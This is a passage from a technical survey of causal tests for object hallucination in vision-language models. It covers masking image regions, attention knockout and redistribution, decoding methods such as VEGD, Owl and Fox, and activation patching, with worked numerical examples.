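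The labels name more specific causes than the test can identify. If the model mentions a microwave because of the stove, masking the stove can remove the microwave from the output, and the case counts as visual uncertainty even though nothing in the picture looked like a microwave. A word can also remain in the output for visual reasons after the mask is applied. For example, a papaya mistaken for an apple may extend beyond the masked patches, and the rest of it can still look like an apple.

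This test has no control either, since Wang and colleagues did not mask patches of the same size elsewhere. In one of their examples, a picture of a cat at a bathroom sink, the mask removed several hallucinated bottles from the caption, but the new caption also mentioned toothbrushes that the old one had not.

### A remedy for each type

To use the distinction in practice, a method first has to detect the hallucinated words. Wang and colleagues do this with the logit lens, which decodes image tokens into words. For each noun, they decode the three image tokens that receive the most attention in layers 20 to 27. If none matches the noun or a close synonym, the method flags the noun as hallucinated. When the model mentions a real suitcase, the tokens on it decode to pieces of words such as "suit" and "lug" (for "luggage"). When it mentions a nonexistent phone, the attended patch of blurry ground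 does not decode to "phone". The method caught 79.6% of hallucinated objects, and 78.7% of its flags were correct.

The method then masks the attended patches and writes a new caption. If the flagged word is gone, the masking was the remedy. If the word is still there, the method changes the scores for the next word:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{vis}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{mask}}\big)$$

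Here $z_{\text{vis}}$ contains the logit lens scores for the most attended image token, $z_{\text{mask}}$ contains the model's scores with the masked picture, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the image token's scores are 6 for "vent" and 2 for "microwave", and the model's scores with the masked picture are 1 and 7. The combined scores are then 4.5 for "vent" and 3.5 for "microwave" when $\alpha = 0.3$, and the reverse when $\alpha = 0.5$.

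The hallucination rate was lowest at $\alpha = 0$, which ignores the model's own scores and takes the word from the image token alone. In one kitchen picture, the region linked to the hallucinated microwave decoded to "vent", and the corrected caption mentioned a ventilation system. The lens can also supply a strange word, as in another corrected caption where two benches in a parking lot became "two Hinweis signs" ("Hinweis" is German for "notice").

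The table shows how LLaVA-1.5's captions changed when the researchers applied each remedy to all flagged words, and when they used both.

| Remedy | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 20.4% |
| Masking only | 34.2% | 13.9% |
| Injecting visual evidence only | 40.8% | 16.4% |
| Both | 26.8% | 10.0% |

On AMBER, CHAIR fell from 6.9% to 2.8% while coverage stayed at about 51%, so the captions did not improve just by mentioning fewer objects. The improvement was smaller for Qwen2-VL, whose CHAIR_S fell from 31.4% to 24.0%. Qwen2-VL hallucinated less to begin with, and the logit lens could read its image tokens only in the last one or two layers, which made the detector less accurate.

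The combination's advantage shows that the second remedy, injection, removes errors that masking leaves behind. Wang and colleagues also take it as evidence for two distinct mechanisms. But injection replaces the model's word with the name of the attended region, which can correct an error whether it came from context, a text prior or an incompletely masked look-alike.

### Masks of equal area

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, added the control that the other two tests lack. They used yes/no questions from the adversarial COCO split of POPE and measured LLaVA-1.5's margin $m$, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". For each question, they masked either a region of interest or a control region of equal area. The effect specific to the region is the drop in the margin under the first mask minus the drop under the second:

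$$\text{effect} = (m - m_{\text{region}}) - (m - m_{\text{control}}) = m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{region}}$$

For example, suppose a picture shows a chair and the model answers "yes" with a margin of 2.0, or a probability of 88% if "yes" and "no" are the only options. Masking the chair lowers the margin by 3.5 to −1.5 and the probability of "yes" to 18%. Masking an equally large piece of wall lowers the margin by only 0.2 to 1.8 and the probability to 86%. The effect specific to the chair is 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3.

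The first experiment used 1,263 questions about objects that were in the picture. The model found the object in 1,200 cases and missed it in 63. Li and colleagues paired each miss with a correct answer about the same kind of object, choosing the one whose object took up the most similar area in the picture. Without this matching, the correct answers might involve larger objects than the misses, such as buses rather than spoons, and masking a bus removes far more of the picture.

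Masking the object's region had an average effect of 3.32 when the model answered correctly and 0.57 when it missed the object. The model therefore relied heavily on that region when it found the object. Part of the difference comes from grouping the results by whether the model was correct, because a model that misses a chair has probably drawn little evidence from it, which leaves little for the mask to remove.

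Attention to the object showed a similar difference. Li and colleagues divided the object's share of image attention by its share of the image patches. This ratio was typically 1.7 times as high for correct answers as for misses in layers 10 to 20, and 1.2 times as high in layers 21 to 31.

### The wrong object behind a wrong yes

The second experiment tested hallucination. The model wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of 1,500 questions about absent objects. Before masking anything, Li and colleagues chose a real object in each picture as the suspected cause, picking the one whose region received the most middle-layer attention relative to its size.

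They then matched each wrong "yes" with a correct "no" in three respects:

- Both questions ask about the same kind of object, because models report some objects more readily than others.
- The suspects have similar areas, because a larger mask removes more of the picture.
- The pictures are matched on how many kinds of objects they contain, because cluttered scenes may be harder.

The main result comes from 136 of these pairs, in which the control masks touched no annotated object. Masking the suspect corrected 23.5% of the wrong answers (32 of 136), compared with 2.2% (3 of 136) for masking the control region. The average effect specific to the suspect was 0.75 for wrong answers and 0.02 for the matched correct ones.

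This is good evidence that some hallucinations depend on a particular region. The control rules out the explanation that masking any part of the image changes the answer. Masking also had almost no effect on correct answers, which shows that hiding a prominent object does not generally push the model toward "no".

The other 76.5% of wrong answers may also depend partly on the suspect. A drop of 0.75 reverses an answer only if the model gave "yes" a probability below 68%, so a more confident wrong answer could drop by the same amount and still count as uncorrected.

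One weakness of the control is that it always covers background, while the suspect is always an object. Masking a second, less attended object in the same picture would show whether the more attended one caused the error. The test also does not distinguish objects that resemble the wrongly reported one from objects that often appear with it. When the model wrongly reports a bicycle, the suspect may be a motorcycle, which looks similar, or a cyclist's helmet, which often appears with a bicycle.

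### VEGD's two runs

Li and colleagues used these findings to build a decoding method, VEGD. For each question or caption request, VEGD maps the relevant image region, masks that region in a copy of the image, and compares the model's next-word scores for the original and masked images.

To make the map, VEGD takes the heads in layers 10 to 20 that attend strongly to the image and selects the six whose attention forms the most compact shapes. It measures compactness by splitting a head's strong attention into connected patches and computing $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of that attention in patch $c$. One patch gives 0, and two equal patches give 0.69. The average over the six heads pointed to the right object in 63.2% of questions about objects that were in the image, compared with 27.8% for the average over all heads.

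VEGD then masks every location with an above-average value on the map. While the model runs on the original and masked pictures, VEGD strengthens attention to those locations in the last seven layers. This is meant to keep the model focused on the evidence in the original picture, and to prevent it from drawing support from other parts of the masked one.

The last step depends on how much the two runs disagree. Let $z$ and $z_{\text{mask}}$ be the scores with the original and the masked picture, and let $D$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between their word probabilities. Then

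$$\text{adjusted score} = \begin{cases} z + 3\,z_{\text{mask}} & \text{if } D < 0.5\\ 2z - z_{\text{mask}} & \text{if } D \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

On the COCO part of POPE, VEGD raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy over the three splits from 80.58% to 85.92%. This improvement came from fewer hallucinations, unlike the one from VCD. The published figures imply that the model answered yes for about 14% of absent objects, down from 25%, and still found about 86% of present ones.

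For captions of up to 128 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 53.0% to 48.4% while recall rose from 71.1% to 78.6%. Across five more recent models and two caption lengths, CHAIR_S fell by 3.6 percentage points on average and recall rose by 2.3. With the longer captions, CHAIR_S fell from 31.2% to 26.2% for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 31.8% to 31.2% for InternVL3.

These gains may come partly from making sampling less random, as with CausalMM. When the two runs produce similar logits, $z + 3z_{\text{mask}}$ is about $4z$, so the logit gap between two words becomes about four times as large. In a choice between two words, one with a 73% chance then has a 98% chance, even if the map highlights the wrong region.

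Li and colleagues also used the same random sampling to test ONLY, an earlier method from which VEGD takes its measure of disagreement. ONLY reached 84.88% on the COCO part of POPE, so VEGD's own additions may account for about one percentage point of its improvement of more than five.

Like CausalMM, VEGD can strengthen a false cue. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a bicycle, and the picture shows only a motorcycle. With the original picture, the margin for "yes" is 1.5, a probability of 82%. With the motorcycle masked, the margin is −1.5, or 18%, so masking alone would correct the answer. But because the two probabilities differ by 0.64, VEGD uses the second line of the formula and gets 2 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, which raises the probability of the wrong answer to 99%.

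If the motorcycle's influence is weaker, the formula works as intended. With margins of 0.6 and −0.3, the disagreement is only 0.22. The first line then gives 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.3, and "no" becomes the more likely answer.

These calculations leave out the strengthened attention. Li and colleagues argue that attending to the motorcycle preserves the details the model needs to tell it from a bicycle, which could lower the first margin. But in their test on the adversarial split, strengthening attention raised VEGD's accuracy only from 80.37% to 81.43%, compared with 75.93% for the baseline.

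### Why the logit lens gives two answers

Che and colleagues found tokens that decode to the hallucinated object, while Wang and colleagues found that attended regions usually do not. These findings can both be right because the two groups decoded different tokens and used different criteria for a match.

The three papaya tokens in EAZY come from a single picture. Che and colleagues had chosen them because removing them eliminated the apples and oranges, so they were the most likely to decode to such words. They also considered the top five words for each token. Wang and colleagues took the most attended tokens, whatever their effect, and used only the top word for each. A token that decodes to "fruit" first and "apple" second would support EAZY's finding but might not count as a match in Wang and colleagues' test.

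The miss rates of Wang and colleagues' detector suggest that matches are fairly common. The detector misses a hallucinated object when one of the decoded tokens matches the word. It missed 15% of hallucinated objects when it decoded one token per word, 20% with three, and 33% with five, the number EAZY uses. It also misses some objects because it skips words with little image attention, but the percentage missed this way should not depend on how many tokens it decodes. The increase from 15% to 33% therefore implies that for at least 18% of hallucinated objects, one of the five most attended tokens decoded to the object or a synonym.

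The logit lens is also unreliable. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with the vectors of words in real sentences. This method made 68% of the image tokens interpretable, averaged over 15 VLMs and all layers, compared with only 24% for the logit lens. The logit lens tends to work best in late layers, and it sometimes returns a likely next word instead of the token's content.

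A region that does not decode to "phone" may therefore still contain information that suggests a phone. The lens has decoded real objects in the same layers of LLaVA-1.5, which is evidence that it does not generally fail there, but a blurry patch may be harder to decode than a suitcase.

A region can also influence a word without decoding to it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the region that caused the model to hallucinate a handbag decoded to "bottle", but the hallucination disappeared when they masked that region.

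### Why 74%, two thirds and 23.5% measure different things

The three tests give very different shares of hallucinations that disappear after an erasure, but they differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Che and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors removed | 74.2% | About two thirds | 23.5% |
| Cases | Objects in 200 images that reliably cause errors | Objects in captions of 500 random images | 136 of 453 wrong yes answers |
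| Erased | Five most attended tokens per word | Most attended patches | One real object |
| New output | A whole caption | A whole caption | Yes or no |
| Removed by control | Not reported | Not reported | 2.2% |

The choice of layer probably matters little. The supplement to *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* reports a CHAIR_S of 39.8%, 38.8% and 41.7% when EAZY takes its attention weights from layers 10, 15 and 25, respectively. Erasing pixels instead of tokens also makes little difference. Che and colleagues measured a CHAIR_S of 39.0% when they erased the image patches, 40.4% when they zeroed the encoder's output and 38.8% when they zeroed the image tokens.

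The form of the output probably matters much more. A model can drop the microwave from a caption by writing about something else. A yes/no question mentions the microwave, so the error disappears only if the model changes its answer. The question itself may also make "yes" more likely, and masking the picture does not remove that influence.

Captions are also sensitive to changes in their wording. According to *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026), about 95% of hallucinations occur within three tokens of a token that barely depends on the image. If erasing five unrelated tokens removed, say, half of the hallucinated objects from captions, only 24 of EAZY's 74 percentage points would be due to the choice of tokens. That would be close to the 21-point difference between suspect and control in the yes/no test.

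Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping the caption fixed and measuring only how the probability of each object word changes. *Focus Matters* (2026) does this for a different intervention, which changes the values that image tokens with *low* attention pass on. Replacing these values with an average lowered the log-probability of hallucinated words by a mean of 0.156, making those words about 14% less likely. Using values from other images lowered it by 0.190, or about 17% in probability. Words for real objects were much less affected.

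This result also makes the missing control in EAZY more important. If changing little-attended tokens makes hallucinated words less likely, zeroing random tokens may also remove some of those words. A direct comparison with the 23.5% would need a fixed caption, a mask over the most attended patches and a control mask of equal area.

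## Tests that cut or redirect attention links

Cutting attention links stops only chosen tokens from attending to the stove's image tokens, whereas erasing those image tokens removes them from every later step of the model. For example, a researcher can block attention to the stove from the position that generates the next word, but leave it intact for the question and the first half of the caption. If "microwave" then becomes less likely, the word probably depended on direct attention to the stove. If its probability doesn't change, the stove's influence may have arrived earlier, through the question or a word such as "kitchen".

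### Attention knockout and the freed attention

Attention knockout blocks a link by adding minus infinity to its score before the softmax. Blocking a link also strengthens the head's other links, as in the first section's example. If the blocked tokens had a combined weight of $B$, the softmax multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-B)$.

Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to the system tokens, the fixed text before the image, such as a start marker and a general instruction. This share is realistic for VLMs because the start marker is a strong attention sink.

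| | System | Image | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Image blocked | 0.78 | 0 | 0.22 |
| System blocked | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| System removed after the softmax | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Blocking the image multiplies the remaining attention weights by only 1.11, but blocking the system tokens multiplies them by 3.33. Blocking the system tokens therefore more than triples the head's attention to the image, although the image tokens' scores haven't changed.

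The freed attention makes a knockout harder to interpret. Let $v_B$ be the attention-weighted average of the blocked tokens' value vectors, and $v_R$ the same average for the remaining tokens. The head's normal output is $B v_B + (1-B) v_R$, and its output after the knockout is $v_R$. The difference is

$$B v_B + (1-B) v_R - v_R = B\,(v_B - v_R)$$

A knockout therefore compares the blocked tokens with the tokens that receive their attention instead. Even if the blocked tokens contribute nothing ($v_B = 0$), the output changes by $B v_R$. To measure only the blocked tokens' contribution, a researcher can set their weights to 0 after the softmax and leave the other weights unchanged, as in the last row of the table.

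### When the model still needs the image

Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used knockout to test when Qwen2.5-VL-32B needs direct access to the image. They blocked all links to the image tokens from either the question or the answer, varied the layer or word at which the block began, and measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

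In one task, the model counted the objects of a given color among six or seven shapes. When it gave only the final number, blocking the answer's links caused no observed loss of accuracy. Blocking the question's links reduced accuracy only if the block began by about layer 44 of 64, or by about layer 24 when the model counted objects in photographs. The question tokens apparently held the information the model needed before it began to answer.

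When the model reasoned step by step, its accuracy continued to depend on the image after it began writing. Blocking the answer's attention links to the image after the first token lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points on one set of 50 pictures, depending on the computing setup. The loss was about a third smaller when the block began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64. The loss disappeared when the researchers kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer at once, so the instruction itself was not the cause.

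The effect of a block also depends on what the model has already written. In a harder task, the model counted the objects of one color in one quarter of the picture. A block just before it wrote the first color it needed lowered its score by 16.7 points, but a block after it had written enough to work out the answer did not lower it.

Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image tokens' keys and values with those from a version of the picture with recolored objects. This swap moved the model's answers toward the count in the recolored picture if it was made before the model had written the colors, but not afterward. Recoloring an irrelevant object hardly changed accuracy, so the effect did not arise simply because the swap disrupted the model's processing.

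The model also stores visual information outside the written words. The researchers made it continue from the same 64 tokens and then blocked its access to the image. Accuracy fell from 87% to 81% when the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% when they had not.

These tasks test counting rather than object hallucination, but they show why cutting the link from the stove to "microwave" might not remove an error that the stove caused. By that point, the question tokens and the words "a kitchen with a stove" may already contain enough information to produce the error. Osaka and colleagues point out that a loss of zero does not show that the model ignores the image, because other paths can compensate.

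*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traced one of these paths in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model was given strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and had to name the letter inside the star. It identifies the matching panel at the token for "star". Sixteen "relay heads" then carry that panel's location to the colon just before the answer.

When the researchers blocked these heads' attention from the colon to the text tokens, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers. Although this removed only links between text tokens, the model could no longer find the right part of the picture. Attention to text therefore does not necessarily mean reliance on a language prior.

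### System tokens and the bias toward yes

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tests two explanations of why VLMs answer yes too often. The image-centric hypothesis is that the model attends too little to the image. The system-mediated hypothesis is that system tokens receive unnecessary attention, which leaves too little for both the image and the question.

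The main test takes all attention away from the system tokens in the last eight of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers and divides it between the image and the question in proportion to their original shares. If $\alpha_s$ is the system tokens' share and $\alpha_r$ the share of the image or the question, the new share is

$$\alpha_r' = \alpha_r + \alpha_s \cdot \frac{\alpha_r}{1-\alpha_s} = \frac{\alpha_r}{1-\alpha_s}$$

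Within a single head, this redistribution gives the same weights as knocking out the system tokens. Chan and colleagues also removed the system attention without redistributing it. Comparing the two results separates the effect of losing the system tokens from the effect of shifting their attention to other tokens.

The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered with "yes". HallusionBench includes optical illusions and reasoning questions, NaturalBench pairs the same questions with similar pictures, and Winoground uses captions that differ only in word order.

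| | HallusionBench | NaturalBench | Winoground | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share of yes | 42.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| No intervention | 89.8 | 85.7 | 95.4 | 42.3 |
| Image attention doubled | 88.2 | 83.8 | 94.6 | 40.1 |
| System attention removed | 89.3 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 41.2 |
| System attention redistributed | 59.6 | 66.7 | 75.4 | 29.0 |

Removing attention to the system tokens alone changed almost nothing, so their content does not cause the bias. The large effect comes from strengthening attention to the image and the question. An ordinary knockout alone could easily have led researchers to conclude that the system tokens themselves push the model toward answering yes.

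Chan and colleagues then moved attention between two groups at a time. On HallusionBench, moving it from the system tokens to the question raised accuracy from 45.6% to 58.0%, while moving it to the image raised accuracy to 51.5%. Both transfers move the same amount, so this is good evidence that the image is not the only group lacking attention. Moving attention from the question to the image gave 47.2%, but that comparison is less fair because the question usually has much less attention to move. In the example head, the image would end up with 0.30 instead of 0.80.

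It is less clear that the model became better at telling true statements from false ones. Even the 58.0% score on HallusionBench is about what a model would get by always answering no (57.8%). On POPE, the published figures imply that redistribution reduced the share of present objects the model found from about 90% to 81% on all three splits. It also reduced the share of absent objects the model wrongly said were present, from 25.7% to 10.4% on the adversarial split but only from 9.3% to 3.3% on the random split. Accuracy therefore rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the adversarial split and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the random split.

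To explain this pattern, Chan and colleagues suggest that system attention makes the model rely on coarse impressions, which are enough for many MME questions but not for questions about details. The similarity between image and text vectors fell from 0.139 to 0.095 on POPE, which fits this explanation.

A general shift toward answering "no" would also explain most of the pattern. Such a shift would help where the model answers "yes" too often and hurt on MME, where the model already answered "yes" too rarely. A simple control would be to subtract a constant from the logit of "yes". If that worked as well as redistribution, there would be no reason to think that redistribution made the model use more visual detail.

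### Boosting the image and weakening the text

The Owl method also shifts attention between image and text, but in both directions, and compares the results. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats visual and textual attention as two mediators between the inputs and the answer. For each layer, Owl divides the average attention per image token by the average per text token. This ratio tends to be lower for hallucinated words.

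Their interventions provide stronger evidence than this correlation. Increasing attention to the image reduced hallucinations but also shortened captions, while increasing attention to the text led to more hallucinations and longer captions. Since errors tend to come late in a caption, some of the effect may come from the change in length.

Owl runs the model twice for each word. One run favors the image and the other favors the text:

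$$\begin{aligned}
\text{image-favored:}\quad & A_{\text{image}}(1+\alpha),\quad A_{\text{text}}(1-\beta)\\
\text{text-favored:}\quad & A_{\text{image}}(1-\alpha),\quad A_{\text{text}}(1+\beta)
\end{aligned}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. In the example head, the image-favored run raises the image's weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowers the question's from 0.20 to 0.10. The formulas do not rescale the weights, so their sum falls to 0.94. Owl then combines the two runs' probabilities for each word:

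$$\text{score} = 1.2\,\log p_{\text{image-favored}} - 0.2\,\log p_{\text{text-favored}}$$

Suppose "microwave" and "kettle" are equally likely in the image-favored run, but "microwave" is four times as likely as "kettle" in the text-favored run. Combining the two runs makes "microwave" 24% less likely than "kettle", since $4^{-0.2}$ is about 0.76.

According to the accompanying text, Owl increases $\alpha$ to intervene more strongly in layers where the ratio is low, but the published formula decreases it. For example, if the ratio is half the threshold, the formula lowers $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.3. The code may differ from the formula.

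For LLaVA-1.5, Owl lowered CHAIR_S from 47.4% with greedy decoding to 26.2%, and CHAIR_I from 16.4% to 8.1%, while making captions only about a tenth shorter. Accuracy fell slightly on VQAv2, a general benchmark of questions about pictures, from 80.0% to 78.2%, but rose from 48.8% to 52.5% on VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people.

These results are the best of 20 runs, so typical runs are probably worse. The POPE scores also look odd, because Owl did slightly better on the adversarial split (90.5%) than on the random one (90.2%), though the adversarial questions are meant to be harder.

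### Choosing heads instead of boosting everything

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Fox, a later method from the same group. The researchers compared 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5 and found that image attention, averaged over all heads and layers, largely overlapped between the two groups. Because total image attention was a poor sign of hallucination, they looked instead for individual heads that attend to the system tokens and have no clear focus in the image.

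To measure focus, Fox rescales a head's image weights to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which is low for a few bright patches and high for an even spread. It then multiplies the entropy by the head's attention to the system tokens:

$$S = m_{\text{sys}} \cdot H_{\text{vis}}, \qquad H_{\text{vis}} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the system tokens and spreads the rest evenly over all 576 image tokens, the entropy is 6.36 and the risk score is 4.45. If it spreads the rest evenly over only ten image tokens, the entropy is 2.30 and the score is 1.61.

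On the 2,000 samples, a weighted sum of this score over 32 heads reached an AUROC of 81.8%. Attention to the system tokens alone, combined over all heads, reached 82.3%, so the entropy probe did not clearly improve detection. Both figures may overstate performance on new samples, because the head weights came from the same 2,000 samples.

For LLaVA-1.5, Fox changes the 45% of heads with the highest scores in each of layers 2 to 13. That is 15 heads per layer, or 180 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is broader than the paper's term "surgical" suggests. Fox subtracts a large constant $\gamma$ from these heads' attention scores when they process the last token of the prompt or the most recent word.

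Subtracting the same constant from every score should leave the attention weights unchanged, since the constant cancels out in the softmax. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on rounding to change the weights. In a common 16-bit format, representable numbers near 10,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting 10,000 from scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 therefore turns all four into −10,000, and the weights change from 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08 to 0.25 each. Only a score several points above the others would still get a larger weight.

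According to its formula, Fox flattens the head's attention rather than cutting the link to the system tokens. Most of LLaVA-1.5's input tokens are image tokens, so a flattened head gives most of its attention to the image as a whole. This resembles the uniform attention that CausalMM uses in its impaired run, except that Fox adds the resulting scores instead of subtracting them. Yu and colleagues show four heads whose image attention became more concentrated after the intervention. Flattening would not usually do this, so the code may work differently from the formula.

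Because the changed run can produce repetitive text, Fox combines it with the normal one. It measures their disagreement $d$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, using only words with at least a tenth of the top word's probability. The final score is

$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \lambda\, z_{\text{changed}}, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } d < 0.2\\ d & \text{if } d \ge 0.2\end{cases}$$

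The divergence is at most 1, so the changed run has *less* influence when the runs disagree strongly than when they agree. When they agree completely, the formula triples every score, which makes sampling less random. This accounts for much of the POPE result: ordinary sampling averaged 81.48% over the three splits and Fox averaged 85.97%, but Fox reached only 81.75% with $\lambda = 0$ in cases of agreement.

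Some of the difference may still be real correction, since the two runs can favor different answers even when their divergence is below 0.2. Greedy decoding gives a better estimate, because tripling the scores does not change which word ranks highest. With greedy decoding, Fox raised the average from 84.79% to 86.31% and lowered CHAIR_S from 50.9% to 42.6%. It also did better on POPE than the same intervention on randomly chosen heads, which is evidence that the risk score selects useful heads to intervene on.

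Numbers from different papers are not comparable, even within this group. For example, CausalMM's CHAIR_S for LLaVA-1.5 is 35.8% in the Owl paper and 47.6% in the Fox paper.

### Separating image and text inside a head

Causal Route Gating avoids redistributing attention by intervening after the softmax. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*, split each head's output into one part from image tokens and one from text tokens. The two parts add up exactly to the original output, and each has its own gate, which can weaken it without strengthening the other.

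Let $\ell$ be the log-probability of the word the model is about to write. The image route's effect is the drop in $\ell$ when its gate closes, and the text route's effect is the same for the text:

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

Suppose a head gives a quarter of its attention to the image and the rest to text. Its image route lowers the log-probability of "microwave" by 0.4, and its text route raises it by 0.9, for a total of +0.5. Closing the text gate leaves −0.4, a drop of 0.9. Knocking out the text tokens would also quadruple the image weights, so the total would be about −1.6. That drop of about 2.1 would make the text route look more than twice as influential as it is.

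Measuring both routes exactly in all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5 would take 2,048 extra runs per word. Cheng and colleagues instead estimate the effects from one normal run and one gradient, which measures how sensitive $\ell$ is to each head's output. Multiplying this sensitivity by a route's output gives the approximate effect.

The method only changes heads in which the two routes pull in opposite directions. Among these, it picks the heads in which the text route dominates most:

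- If the image route opposes the word and the text route supports it, the gate reduces the text route to between 0 and 50% of its strength.
- If the image route supports the word and the text route opposes it, the gate leaves between 50% and 100%.

With this method, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 52.8% to 34.2%. Recall stayed at about 77% and captions became slightly longer, so the improvement doesn't come from captions that describe less. The first rule alone gave 34.7%, and the second alone gave 35.2%. Each rule therefore gives nearly the full improvement by itself, which is surprising if the first targets language priors and the second only reduces noise.

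On the adversarial split of POPE, accuracy rose from 78.96% to 84.43%. The baseline is identical to the one Leng and colleagues obtained with random sampling, but Cheng and colleagues use greedy decoding unless they state otherwise. Part of the gain may therefore come from greedy decoding, which by itself added 2.3 points over sampling on this split in the Fox experiments.

The second rule could also strengthen a spurious visual feature. When a papaya looks like an apple, the image route supports "apple", and the text route may oppose it. Weakening the text route then makes the error more likely. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their method cannot correct errors that both routes support.

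The name "text route" can also mislead, because the route contains everything that comes from text positions, and the relay heads in Qwen3-VL show that these positions can carry visual information. A head that reads the star's location from the word "star" would seem to rely on text, but suppressing its text route could remove visual evidence.

### Pointing heads at a region

Redirection chooses a new target for the attention instead of leaving it to the softmax. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) searched Qwen3-VL-8B for heads whose attention follows the part of the image that the model is describing. They showed the model six-panel comic strips and asked about each panel in turn. A head scored highly if it attended to the panel in the question. They called the 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7% of the total, "gaze heads".

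When the model described a strip freely, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. To test whether the heads steer the description or only follow it, Gandikota and Bau added a very large bonus to their attention scores for one panel's image tokens and an equally large penalty to those for the other panels. They then asked the model what was happening in the strip. A judge model matched the answer to the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Redirecting random heads did not steer the answer, and redirecting all 1,152 heads produced junk.

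When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, the model finished its current description and moved to the new panel within a few tokens. It kept numbering "1, 2, 3" even when it described the panels out of order. The intervention therefore controlled the visual content but left the structure of the text mostly intact. It also worked on regions of ordinary COCO photographs.

This is stronger causal evidence than a drop in accuracy because the prediction is specific. Many kinds of damage can make a model answer wrongly, but damage alone would not make it describe panel 4 when its heads attend to panel 4.

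The intervention still takes attention away from the text as well as from the other panels. The researchers did not change the text tokens' scores, but the weights must sum to 1. In the example head, with its image attention spread evenly over six panels, a bonus of 10 for one panel raises that panel's weight from under 2% to more than 99%, which leaves almost no attention for the text. The experiment shows that attention to a panel is enough to make the model describe it, but not that the heads normally attend to it so exclusively.

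### What each kind of change can prove

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the stove in the kitchen image led the model to write "microwave". Cutting the attention link from the stove to that word tests whether the model needs this link when all others remain. If the model still writes "microwave", the question or the word "kitchen" may have supplied the same information. If it doesn't, the freed attention may have shifted to the empty worktop, which is evidence against a microwave. Setting the stove's weights to zero after the softmax would prevent this shift.

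Boosting attention to the whole image cannot isolate the effect of spurious features because, like CausalMM's correction, it strengthens them along with the real evidence. Fewer hallucinations would show only that the added attention to real evidence helped more than the added attention to spurious features hurt.

Redirection tests whether attention to the stove is enough to produce the error. If pointing the gaze heads at the stove makes "microwave" more likely than pointing them at an equally large piece of wall does, the stove can produce the error. But the model may never attend to the stove that strongly without the intervention, so the result would not show that the stove produced this particular error.

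The best evidence would combine the two more specific tests on the same caption. Removing the attention weights on the stove should make "microwave" less likely, and redirecting the heads to the stove should make it more likely. Doing the same with a patch of wall that had received equal attention should have neither effect. None of these studies made this comparison for a hallucinated word. Their interventions on hallucinating models act on the whole image, the whole text or entire heads, and their experiments on single regions test how models find and describe what is in the image.

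## Tests that restore or silence parts of the model

Researchers can also change the output of one part of the model, rather than cutting a link to change what an attention head receives. The part may be a single head, the attention module that combines all the heads of a layer, or the feed-forward module after it, which processes each token's vector separately. If setting a part's output to zero removes an error, that part was necessary for the error. Researchers can also restore a part's normal output in an otherwise damaged run, and if the error returns, that output was enough to bring it back.

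### Three runs for each question

Activation patching restores parts of the model using three runs. In the clean run, the model answers a question about the original picture, and the researcher stores the output of every part. In the corrupted run, the model answers the same question about a damaged version of the picture, for example with random noise added to its image tokens. The patched run repeats the corrupted run, except that the researcher replaces one part's output with the stored value from the clean run. Everything later in the model then uses the restored value.

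Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measure the result with the margin $\Delta$, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The indirect effect (IE) of a part and the total effect (TE) of the damage are

$$\text{IE} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}$$

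Suppose the model is asked whether a kitchen has a microwave, and the correct answer is "no." In the clean run, the margin for "no" is 2.0, which gives "no" a probability of 88%. With noise, the margin drops to −0.4, or 40%. Restoring the attention module of layer 15 raises it to 0.8, or 69%. The module's indirect effect is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2, half of the total effect of 2.4. The indirect effects of different parts do not have to add up to the total, so the other modules may not account for the other half.

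### Where information about an object travels

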